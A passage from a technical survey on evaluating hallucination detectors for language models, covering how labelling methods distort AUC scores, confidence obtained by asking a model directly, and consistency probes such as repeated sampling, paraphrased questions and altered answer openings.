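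For these reasons some researchers report both properties. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, compared eight ways of estimating confidence for models that answer questions about images. On average across five models, only their own method combined good calibration with good ranking. It uses a model's internal activations, so it isn't a black-box method. Its average ECE of 7.1% and average AUC of 0.786 were still far from perfect.

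### What one wrong label can do

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. Bing made one known mistake in the GPT-4 sample, marking a real work on intellectual property law as invented. Correcting that label lowers the AUC from 0.921 to 0.904, because a title with an agreement score of 0 now counts as real.

Counting ChatGPT's four loosely matched titles as invented lowers its AUC from 0.806 to 0.765, which shows that bad labels can make a detector look better as well as worse. Three of the four titles had agreement scores of 0.67 or more, so the search engine and the author question both tended to pass the same near-copies of real works as real. Four titles are too few to prove much, but this kind of shared error causes the most trouble in larger evaluations.

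### Word overlap as a label

Most detectors are tested on trivia-style questions that come with short reference answers. A program marks each of the model's answers right or wrong, and for years the usual tool for this was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The ROUGE-L score is normally the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum).

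If the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the precision is 1/6, the recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.3, that correct answer counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "Queen Elizabeth I" scores 0.67 against the reference "Queen Elizabeth II" and counts as correct. The choice of cut-off is subjective. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list published evaluations that used 0.3 and others that used 0.5. "The capital is Paris" scores 0.4, so it would count as correct with a cut-off of 0.3 but as a hallucination with 0.5.

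*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much this matters. Its researchers had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer questions from three standard collections, and ran six detectors on the answers. They computed each AUC twice, once with ROUGE-L labels at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which they asked to judge whether each answer was correct. These are the averages over the three collections:

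| Detector | What it uses | Llama: ROUGE-L labels | Llama: judge labels | Mistral: ROUGE-L labels | Mistral: judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Token probabilities over several samples | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings over several samples | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
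| EigenScore | Internal activations over several samples | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | Internal activations | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | Internal activations | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

Nine of the twelve averages fell, and the ranking of the detectors changed. Effective rank came first for Llama and EigenScore for Mistral under ROUGE-L, but semantic entropy came first for both models under the judge. Semantic entropy samples repeated answers and compares their meanings. The largest single fall was for perplexity on one of Mistral's three collections, from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop, dividing the difference by the lower number. Relative to the original AUC, the drop is 31%.

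These comparisons depend on the judge's accuracy. To check it, three people labelled each of 200 Mistral answers, chosen to represent cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. Both automatic methods caught about 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. However, when ROUGE-L marked an answer as wrong, people agreed only 40% of the time, compared with 74% for the judge. These agreement rates are lower than they would be for ordinary answers because of how the sample was selected. The results do show that the judge is more reliable when the two methods conflict, though people still disagreed with 26% of its "wrong" labels.

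Part of the problem was formatting. When the prompt included five worked examples, the models' answers looked more like the reference answers, and the gap between the two sets of AUCs shrank for most detectors.

### Random errors and shared errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* why incorrect labels can change how detectors rank instead of just adding noise to the results. The effect depends on whether the labeling errors are related to the detector's scores.

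If they are unrelated, the damage is predictable. Let $\alpha$ be the share of items labelled real that are in fact invented, $\beta$ the share of items labelled invented that are in fact real, and $A$ the AUC with perfect labels. Counting pairs as before, the expected AUC with the faulty labels is

$$\frac{1}{2} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(A - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 will have a measured AUC of about 0.82, and one with a true AUC of 0.80 will measure about 0.74. Both values move towards 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher, apart from chance variation.

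If the mistakes are related to the scores, no such guarantee holds. Answer length is the clearest case. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, even correct ones, because extra words reduce precision. Many detectors also give long answers worse scores. A detector based on the probability of the whole text does so automatically, since each additional token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Such a detector is counted as right whenever it flags a correct but wordy answer that ROUGE-L has mislabelled.

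Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods with seven ways of labelling answers, on four models and four question collections. Counting the words or characters in an answer did well under the overlap-based labels but came last when another model judged the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* tested the effect of length more directly by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, and recomputing the AUC with ROUGE-L labels. After four repetitions, the AUC had risen from 0.852 to 0.964 on one collection.

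The two studies differ on whether length is useful once the labels are better. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the average length of several answers reached an AUC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral under judge labels, not far below semantic entropy's 0.773 and 0.732. Both results could be right, because the studies used different models and prompts, and the average length over several samples may contain more information than the length of one answer. Length takes almost no computation, so a consistency probe that can't beat it doesn't justify generating extra replies.

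### Another model as judge

Recent judges often match people closely. GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 98.3% of 350 answers that Khanmohammadi and colleagues audited. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the same judge agreed with people on 95.3% of 1,853 answers to questions about common misconceptions. It accepted under 0.5% of the wrong answers there but rejected 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. That could again favour some detectors over others, such as one that lowers its score whenever an answer sounds unsure.

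The judge's labels also depend on its prompt. Suppose the question is who wrote *Hamlet*, the reference is "William Shakespeare", and the model answers "William Shakespeare, around 1600". The date is accurate but absent from the reference. A judge told to flag claims that the reference doesn't support will mark the answer as a hallucination, but one told to flag false claims won't. Valjakka and colleagues call these criteria reference faithfulness and factual correctness.

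To compare them, they labelled 900 answers from three small models by hand as factually correct or not. A second person labelled 300 of these and agreed strongly with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Seven model judges, word-overlap metrics and a program that tests whether one text implies another all agreed with the human labels substantially less than the two people agreed with each other. For most combinations of judge and answering model, replacing a faithfulness prompt with a correctness prompt improved agreement with the human labels and reduced the number of correct answers marked as wrong. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and a judge's general capability did not by itself determine how much the faithfulness prompt worsened its judgements.

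The detectors in this report will look better than they are if one model supplies both the labels and the detector's scores, because the model's blind spots will appear in both. Santilli and colleagues warn of this, and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a version of this problem in which detectors built on language models got inflated results when a language model had also made the labels. It also found that randomly flipped labels made detectors look worse than they were. The 2023 reference study largely avoids the problem of shared blind spots because its labels came from a search engine.

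Evaluators must also decide how to label refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. *CHORD* (2026), which also uses a model as judge, groups them with correct answers, on the grounds that admitting uncertainty is not a confident error. The choice affects how consistency probes score. A model that replies "I don't know" ten times out of ten is perfectly consistent, so a detector that treats agreement as a sign of a correct answer is right under *CHORD*'s convention and wrong under the other.

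### Comparing results across benchmarks

Some test collections use false answers written on purpose instead of a model's own mistakes. HaluEval, a widely used one, pairs correct answers with false ones written by ChatGPT. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) got an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval with a simple comparison of the answers' wording, without using the model under test. One of their own detectors, which reads internal activations, scored 0.96 on the supplied answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

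They also ran SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with ten further samples from the same model. On HaluBench, a collection they class as freely generated, its AUC averaged 0.557 over twelve models, barely better than guessing and well below the 0.7 to 0.8 in the table above. The preprint's figures call for some caution, however, because its text and results table disagree on another collection, RAGTruth. The text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57, but the table gives one method 0.78 and another 0.39.

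Belikova and Rykov (*Mycelium*, October 2026) surveyed the field's benchmarks and concluded that a detector's score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector. They sort benchmarks by three properties: whether the errors arose naturally, were provoked or were written for the benchmark; which kinds of error the labels distinguish; and whether the labels apply to whole answers, single claims or particular words. Two scores are directly comparable only if their benchmarks are similar enough in all three properties and in how they turn a detector's output into a grade.

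The effect of the scoring method is easiest to see with detectors that mark which words in an answer are wrong. In one example, Belikova and Rykov scored the same prediction against labels for characters, words, names and sentences, using the customary measure for each, and the scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. People also disagree about where the errors begin and end. When the researchers scored one person's markings against the majority view of the others, the average was 0.29 if the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 if partial overlap counted.

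Running every detector on the same questions with the same labels removes most of these problems, but the ranking can still depend on the model that answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four detectors on two models of about three billion parameters. For a Llama model, a simple word-overlap detector came first with an AUC of 0.836 and semantic entropy last with 0.691. For a Qwen model, semantic entropy came first with 0.892 and the word-overlap detector third with 0.873, but the Qwen scores are so close that their order means little. Semantic entropy's AUC differed by 0.2 between the two models, which is much larger than the gap between most competing methods.

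## Asking the model directly

Agrawal and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question and counted the "yes" replies. Two other common methods are to read off the probability that the model gives to "True" or "False" when judging the claim, and to ask the model to write down how confident it is. The accuracy of these three methods can differ a good deal. For one model in the question-answering tests described below, the average AUCs of two of them differ by 0.15, about the same as the gap between the better one and a consistency check.

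### Three forms and the access they need

Suppose a model has answered "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia.

| Form | What one asks | Score | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled yes-or-no question | "Is this answer correct?", $n$ times at temperature 1 | Share of replies that contain "yes" | Text only |
| "True" probability | "Is the proposed answer True or False?", once | $p_T/(p_T+p_F)$, from the probabilities of the two words | Token probabilities |
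| Stated confidence | "How confident are you, from 0 to 100?" | The number divided by 100 | Text only |

Reading the probability of "True" requires access to the model's token probabilities, but sampling answers to a yes-or-no question estimates nearly the same quantity. If the model replies with a single word, the expected share of "yes" replies equals the probability it gives to "yes". The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.13 for ten replies at a true probability of 0.8. The two scores differ more if the model writes out some reasoning before its verdict, because the probability then depends on that reasoning. A single reading of the probability is based on one chain of reasoning, while sampling averages over several.

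Stated confidence is less closely tied to these probabilities. The number is ordinary generated text, so a model that writes "80" need not give "True" a probability of 0.8. Models can also express confidence in words. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes methods that convert phrases into numbers, so that "I am not very sure" might become 0.3.

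When token probabilities are available, the probability of the answer itself can be used instead of a question, but it also reflects uncertainty about wording. If a model always gives the same answer but has four equally likely ways to phrase it, each phrasing has a probability of only 25%. Asking the model about the claim avoids this problem, which was one motive for the early work on direct questions.

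### Two papers from 2022

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers to arithmetic questions. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence. The confidence was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so an easy question in a hard category got a low confidence even when the answer was right. For comparison, they trained another copy to give the probability of "True" as a label for its answer.

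They then tested both on different material. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Source of the probability | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| "True" probability, after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Probability of the answer itself, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

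Stated confidence was clearly best on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208. On multiplication and division, it did no better than giving every answer the same confidence. Lin and colleagues showed that a model can learn to state a useful confidence, but not that an untrained model will do so when asked. They also suspected that their trained model wrote only percentages from its training examples, which would leave many answers tied.

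Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied the "True" probability without special training. Their models, built at the AI company Anthropic, had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. A model answered a question, then received the question again with its answer labelled as a proposed answer and a choice between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and computer programs.

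The largest model's answers with a "True" probability above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. This gap in accuracy widened with model size, which suggested that models were getting better at judging answers faster than at producing them. But the probabilities were poor without worked examples in the prompt. They were usually close to 0.5, and on arithmetic nearly all were above it, for wrong answers as well as right ones. Adding 20 worked examples improved calibration more than AUC.

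The judging improved further when the model saw other attempts at the same question. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers at temperature 1, listed them as "brainstormed ideas" and asked whether one of them was true. In their illustration, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, and the model has to judge Monroe. It therefore sees the rival answers and roughly how often each came up. This helped considerably on tasks with short answers and less on programs and worked solutions. (The third wording in the 2023 reference study looks similar but shows other titles, which don't compete with the one in question.)

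This technique partly merges the two kinds of evidence, since the five answers are a repeated-sampling probe that the model itself interprets. It should make the direct question more accurate, but probably also more likely to err where the agreement score errs. If all five samples give the same wrong answer, the list reinforces the mistake, and averaging the model's verdict with an agreement score corrects less than it would if the model had judged the answer without seeing the list.

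Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict, before answering, if it will succeed. They first had it write its prediction as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments. They instead trained an extra output computed from the model's internal activations. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions reached an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on guessing a missing word in a passage.

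A further test compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than it predicted the other's. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but if each model can also predict the other's successes fairly well, much of what they learned may be which questions are hard.

### A lean towards "yes"

A model may answer "yes" too readily, whatever the claim. How much this harms a detector depends on the form of the question. Without this bias, a model might say "yes" to each real title with probability 0.88 and to each invented one with probability 0.5. A bias that multiplies the odds of "yes" by 20 would raise these probabilities to about 0.993 and 0.952.

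| Score | AUC without the bias | AUC with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 1 | 1 |
| Share of "yes" in 10 replies | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Share of "yes" in 100 replies | Nearly 1 | 0.97 |

The exact probabilities still rank every real title above every invented one. But with only ten replies, most titles of both kinds now get ten or nearly ten "yes" answers, and the ranking is lost in ties. Reading the probability directly is therefore the best remedy where the interface allows it. Otherwise, the user has to collect more replies.

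These numbers come from an idealised calculation. Real biases differ between items, and collecting more replies cannot correct for that. A remedy that takes less compute is to reword the question so that "yes" is a less natural answer, for example by mentioning that a language model produced the title. In the 2023 reference study, that wording beat the bare question on the two smaller Llama 2 models but not on GPT-4.

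Another possible remedy is to ask the opposite question as well ("Is this paper made up?") and subtract one score from the other. If the model is equally biased towards "yes" on both questions, the bias roughly cancels. The method would fail if the bias differed between them, so it needs testing on labelled examples before use.

### Changes in wording

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration depended heavily on format. Their models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters and the model only had to answer with a letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy and worsened calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Adding up to 20 worked examples to the prompt didn't fix this.

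The usual remedy is to average the results from several wordings of the question, as Agrawal and colleagues did. This reduces the effect of a bad wording but also dilutes the good ones. A user with a few hundred labelled items can instead test the wordings and keep the best, though it may not suit another model, since different wordings worked best on different models in 2023.

### Overconfidence

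Stated confidence tends to be too high. Xie and colleagues describe experiments in which models often gave too high a number when asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Wang and Zhang suggest that the number may reflect a style of communication the model has learned rather than how likely it is to be right. For example, a model trained to sound helpful could write "95" even when its answer is likely to be wrong.

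Overconfidence worsens calibration but doesn't by itself lower the AUC, which measures ranking. Ranking suffers when the model gives the same high confidence to right and wrong answers.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *Several candidates.* The model lists, say, three possible answers with a confidence for each, so that it has to consider alternatives before it commits to a number. A stricter version adds "none of the above" and requires the numbers to sum to 1.
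- *Reasoning first.* The model explains its answer and only then states a confidence.
- *Multiple choice.* The model picks from a few descriptions of how sure it is, over several questions, and software averages the results.
- *Repetition.* The model states its confidence in several sessions, and software combines the numbers.

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods on four models. They found that combining repeated confidence statements and comparing candidate answers both generally worked well on open-ended questions, though no method was best everywhere. The "none of the above" version is somewhat suspect because the 2022 models rarely chose that option, although newer models may handle it better. Distractor normalization, which compares a claim with made-up rivals, belongs with the combined scores in a later section.

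Raising the temperature can improve the calibration of the "True" probability. Models trained with human feedback tend to give extreme probabilities, and Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of one such model on three sets of questions. With two options, this turns 0.99 into about 0.86 and 0.90 into about 0.71. The order of the scores stays the same, so the correction can't improve AUC. They warned that more intensive training might distort probabilities in ways that a single temperature can't undo.

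### Answers that sound right

The hardest errors to catch are those the model rates as plausible. When Kadavath and colleagues had models of different sizes judge one another's answers, the smaller models' answers were always easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them. A model's own mistakes tend to be borderline cases when it judges them, since it has already generated them over the alternatives. Larger models were better judges, so one remedy is to have a stronger model judge the answer. The result reflects the stronger model's knowledge, which may be what the user wants anyway.

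Another remedy is to show the model rival sampled answers. Of the variants Kadavath and colleagues compared, combining rival answers with 20 worked examples gave the best Brier score on every task. Showing rival answers can only help if one of them is better than the answer being judged.

More recent results suggest that the problem persists. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to judge their own answers and used the probability of a negative verdict as the score. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and from 0.55 to 0.65 on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. Li and colleagues give the number of TruthfulQA test answers for only one model, which had 154. With so few answers, a single AUC could easily be off by 0.08, but all five models scored lower on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA.

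On TruthfulQA, stated confidence did better than the verdict for all five models, though the difference was negligible for the smallest. This may be because the verdict prompt left room for a justification, and popular misconceptions are easy to justify. Testing this guess would require repeating the verdict question with no room to explain.

### The form of the question on 17 datasets

*OpenHalDet* is a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on the same answers to 17 datasets. Its four main models are small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the scoring leaves out abstentions.

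Two of the detectors question the model directly. For stated confidence, the model must reply with a single number between 0 and 1, and software assigns 0.5 if it finds no readable number. For the "False" probability, the model acts as a strict teacher who may write a few sentences before ending with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The benchmark also includes the consistency check SelfCheckGPT, which it runs with five further samples per answer. In one version, a separate program estimates how strongly each sample contradicts each sentence of the original answer.

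On question answering, averaged over eight datasets, these are the AUCs:

| Model | Stated confidence | "False" probability | Entailment-based consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.630 | 0.685 | 0.698 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.619 | 0.769 | 0.626 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.644 | 0.739 | 0.629 |

For Qwen3 8B, stated confidence works about as well as the consistency check, while the "False" probability works far better. For Llama 3.1 8B, the consistency check beats stated confidence by 0.05 and the "False" probability by 0.02. The form of the direct question thus matters as much as the choice between asking directly and checking consistency. Li and colleagues group their detectors by access, which puts stated confidence among the black-box methods and the "False" probability among those that need token probabilities, and averages over these groups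 hide the contrast.

HotpotQA, one of the eight datasets, whose questions require several facts, contributes little reliable information for Qwen3 8B. Every AUC for that model on HotpotQA is a multiple of 1/128, as one would expect with only 64 pairs of right and wrong answers, which could mean as few as 16 answers. Leaving the dataset out lowers the AUC of the "False" probability to 0.740 and barely changes the other two, so the conclusion does not change.

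However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. On average across four datasets, the smallest Llama model wrote about 68 tokens for its verdict and three for its stated confidence. The verdict also comes with a finely graded probability, while stated confidence is a single number that many answers can share. Either difference could explain the gap. The extra writing also takes longer. For 100 examples, stated confidence took about 11 seconds, the verdict 174 and the consistency check 441.

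The question-answering average also combines very different tasks, including multiple choice and reading comprehension. On TriviaQA, which is closest to recalling a reference from memory, the consistency check beat both direct questions for three of the four models. Li and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on Llama 3.3 70B, and the ranking of the methods changed again. Across five question-answering datasets, its average AUC was 0.75 for the "False" probability, 0.72 for stated confidence and 0.65 for the consistency check, compared with 0.74, 0.72 and 0.76 for the 8B model. A larger model doesn't necessarily make consistency more informative, but one model of that size isn't enough to establish a trend.

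Summarisation went badly for both direct questions. The test used news articles, with one-sentence summaries:

| Model | Stated confidence | "False" probability | Entailment-based consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.511 | 0.593 | 0.700 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.636 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.542 | 0.616 | 0.589 |

Stated confidence detected hallucinations about as well as guessing. For Llama 3.2 3B, tested on 200 summaries, the AUC of stated confidence has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.56. Even these values may be too high, because the benchmark uses the test answers to decide which direction of each score means "hallucinated". A detector that ranks slightly backwards therefore gets an AUC slightly above 0.5, and none of the published AUCs is below 0.5.

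No detector exceeded 0.70 on these summaries, not even those that read internal activations. That suggests the labels may be part of the problem. The judge compares each summary with a reference, so it could mark a faithful summary wrong for picking out a different point from the article. Small models may also be poor at checking a summary against a long text. The results are weak evidence about larger commercial models, which may be better at both judging and stating their confidence.

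### Writing errors and judging errors

The theorem by Kalai and colleagues that links errors in writing to errors in judging starts from a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors. The training data contain only valid texts. A judging test draws half its items from the training distribution and half uniformly at random from $E$. The judge accepts a text as valid if the model's probability of generating it exceeds $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{write}}$ is the probability that the model generates an error and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of test items that this rule gets wrong, then

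$$\text{err}_{\text{write}} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term $\delta$ is how much the model and the training distribution differ in the total probability they give to the texts above the cut-off. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after the first stage of training, though later training can increase it.

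Half of the test consists of valid texts and half of random errors, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of random errors that the rule accepts plus the share of valid texts that it rejects.

1. Each accepted error has a model probability above $1/|E|$. The share of errors accepted is therefore no more than the probability that the model generates one of them.
2. The training distribution gives the rejected texts at most $\delta$ more probability than the model does.
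3. The model's probability on rejected texts covers some errors and at most $|V|$ valid texts, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$.

Adding these up, $2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is at most the model's total probability of generating an error, plus $|V|/|E|$ and $\delta$. Rearranging gives the result.

It mainly shows that a model with no good way to tell valid texts from errors will also generate errors. It therefore also limits how often the rule can misjudge a text. If the two correction terms are negligible, a model that writes errors 40% of the time must be able to classify the test items with an error rate of at most 20%, compared with 50% for guessing.

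The same model may still fail to catch its own errors. Suppose there are a million possible errors and the model spreads its 40% error probability evenly over 1,000 of them. Each has a probability of 0.04%, far above the cut-off of one in a million, so the rule accepts all 1,000. On the random errors in the test, this is a mistake rate of only 0.1%. But the model never writes any other errors, so the rule catches none of the errors it does write.

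The result also doesn't cover questions in words, because a model's "yes" or "no" need not follow the cut-off rule. The model's answer could be worse than the rule's, because of the biases described above, or better, because a question can draw on related knowledge that the probability of a single sentence doesn't reflect. GPT-4 reached an AUC of 0.887 when asked directly about its own titles, which shows that a direct question can work on the errors a model actually makes, but the theorem neither predicts that figure nor rules it out.

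## Consistency probes and how agreement is measured

Every consistency probe changes something from one question to the next, and that change largely determines which errors the probe can catch.

| Probe | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Only the random draw | "When was she born?", asked again |
| Paraphrased question | The wording | "What is her date of birth?" |
| Changed opening | The first words of the answer | "When was she born? I am not sure but it could be ..." |
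| Indirect question | The subject, from the item to a detail of it | "Who wrote this paper?" |
| Reconstruction | The direction, from answer to question | "Which question has this answer?" |

### Asking the same question again

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applies repeated sampling to long answers and checks them sentence by sentence:

1. The model writes the answer to be checked, usually at a low temperature.
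2. Software sends the same prompt several more times at a higher temperature and keeps the replies as samples.
3. The software compares each sentence of the original answer with each sample and records how strongly the two disagree.
4. It averages these numbers over the samples. A high average marks the sentence as a likely hallucination.

The test used 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. The method outperformed the other detectors on single sentences and on whole passages, even though some of them used token probabilities.

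*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists five ways to make the comparison in the third step: similarity between word representations, quiz questions about the passage, word frequencies, an entailment model and a prompt to a language model. The prompt was clearly the most accurate, but it needs a lot of computation. Checking a passage of eight sentences against ten samples takes 80 comparisons, in addition to generating the samples.

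A sentence can also be too large a unit to check. If a model writes "Born in Leeds in 1931, she trained as an architect", the samples might all agree on her profession but disagree on the year. Wang and Zhang describe a later method that breaks each answer into single facts and then checks how consistently the samples support each one.

### Rewording the question

Repeated sampling can't reveal an error that depends on how the question is worded, because the wording never changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, illustrate this with the number 3691, which is prime:

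| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Is 3691 a prime number?" | No, it is divisible by 7 and 13 |
| The same question | No, it is divisible by 7 and 13 |
| The same question | No, it is divisible by 7 and 19 |
| "Is the number 3691 prime?" | Yes |
| "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" | Yes |
| "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" | Yes |

Repeated sampling finds complete agreement on a false answer. All three rewordings contradict it, including the first, which barely differs from the original question. (Dividing 3691 by 7 leaves 2, and dividing it by 13 leaves 12.)

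The full procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. A language model writes ten questions with the same meaning.
3. It then compares each new question with the original, and software discards any whose meaning has changed.
4. The model answers each remaining question once.
5. A language model decides whether each new question and answer, taken together, mean the same as the original pair. The score is the share of pairs that don't.

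The fifth step compares question-answer pairs because the answers alone can mislead. "No" to "Is 3691 prime?" and "Yes" to "Can 3691 be divided by some other number?" look like opposites, but both mean that 3691 is not prime.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with repeated sampling on GPT-3.5, using ten extra answers for each method. HotpotQA and NQ-open are collections of general-knowledge questions.

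| Test | AUC, repeated sampling | AUC, paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| US senators and their colleges | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| NQ-open | 0.705 | 0.772 |

The first two rows probably overstate the benefit. Every number in the prime test was prime, so the right answer was always "yes", and the researchers supplied the false "no" answers themselves. Any rewording that made the model say "yes" more often would have improved the score, whether or not the model used knowledge of the number. The senator test had a similar problem because the right answer was always "no".

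The other two rows are better evidence, since GPT-3.5 wrote those answers and people labelled them. Each test had only 250 examples, so a gain of seven percentage points isn't conclusive by itself. But Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and rewording helped all three models on both collections, by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Most of the benefit came from the first five rewordings, and the researchers suggest that two to four are enough in practice.

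Rewording can also disturb correct answers. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, collected two sets of six answers from GPT-3.5 for each of about 370,000 questions, one by repeating the question and the other by asking the original and five rewordings.

| | Same question six times | Original and five rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect) | 0.815 | 0.690 |
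| Most common answer correct | 68.7% | 67.4% |
| All six answers correct | 56.4% | 44.3% |
| At least one answer correct | 78.3% | 79.4% |

The share of questions with six correct answers fell by 12 percentage points after rewording, so a detector that required all six answers to agree would raise many more false alarms, while only about 1% more questions received at least one correct answer. The table doesn't show how often rewording broke up unanimous wrong answers, which is how it would help a detector, so it's unclear from these results whether rewording is worthwhile overall.

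The two studies also reworded questions differently. Watson and colleagues told the model to rewrite each question in "radically different ways", at temperature 1, and do not describe checking that the meaning stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues generated rewordings at temperature 0 and filtered them. Some of the agreement lost in the larger study may therefore be due to the model answering slightly different questions.

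SPUQ (2024) varies both the wording and the temperature. According to Wang and Zhang, repeated sampling mainly measures how varied a model's outputs are, while changes to the prompt also measure how sensitive the model is to small differences in its input. SPUQ gives less weight to rewordings that stray from the original. If $w_i$ is the similarity between rewording $i$ and the original question, and $a_i$ the similarity between their answers, the agreement score is

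$$\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose three rewordings have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 to the original question. The first two produce the original answer and the third produces a completely different one. A plain average would be 0.67, but the weighted score is 0.82 because the third rewording is less similar to the original and so counts for less.

### Changing how the answer begins

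Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, leave the question alone and change the start of the answer. Their probe needs only one extra reply:

1. The model answers the question at temperature 0.
2. It receives the question again, followed by the beginning of an answer, such as "I am not sure but it could be", and completes the sentence.
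3. An entailment model, a program that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, compares the two answers.

The researchers tried this on a version of GPT-3 with about 1,000 questions from each of two collections and checked by hand whether the answer had changed.

| Opening words | Collection | Correct answers that stayed the same | Wrong answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
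| "I am not sure but it could be" | HotpotQA | 87.5% | 45.2% |
| "I am not sure but it could be" | NQ-open | 90.3% | 43.3% |
| "It must be" | HotpotQA | 82.8% | 32.9% |
| "It must be" | NQ-open | 88.9% | 40.9% |

"It must be" separated correct from wrong answers at least as well as "I am not sure", so the effect did not depend on expressing doubt. The probe seems to work by disturbing the way the model usually reaches an answer, much as a paraphrased question does.

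They then ran the automatic version on larger sets of 5,949 and 3,610 questions:

| Method | AUC, HotpotQA | AUC, NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| "It must be" | 0.746 | 0.723 |
| "I am not sure but it could be" | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.700 | 0.651 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.665 | 0.638 |

The new probe scores about the same as SelfCheckGPT with eight samples on HotpotQA, and higher on NQ-open. Needing fewer replies is a more reliable advantage than the higher score, because a different opening scored best on each dataset and a user would not know in advance which to choose. The SelfCheckGPT samples were also drawn at temperature 0.5, where agreement is less informative, so a higher temperature might have narrowed the gap.

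Most of the probe's value comes from detecting whether an answer changed. The formula for yes-or-no detectors converts the hand-checked rates for "I am not sure" to AUCs of 0.71 and 0.74. The entailment model's finely graded scores gave similar AUCs of 0.73 and 0.74, though on larger sets of questions.

### Asking for a detail and working backwards

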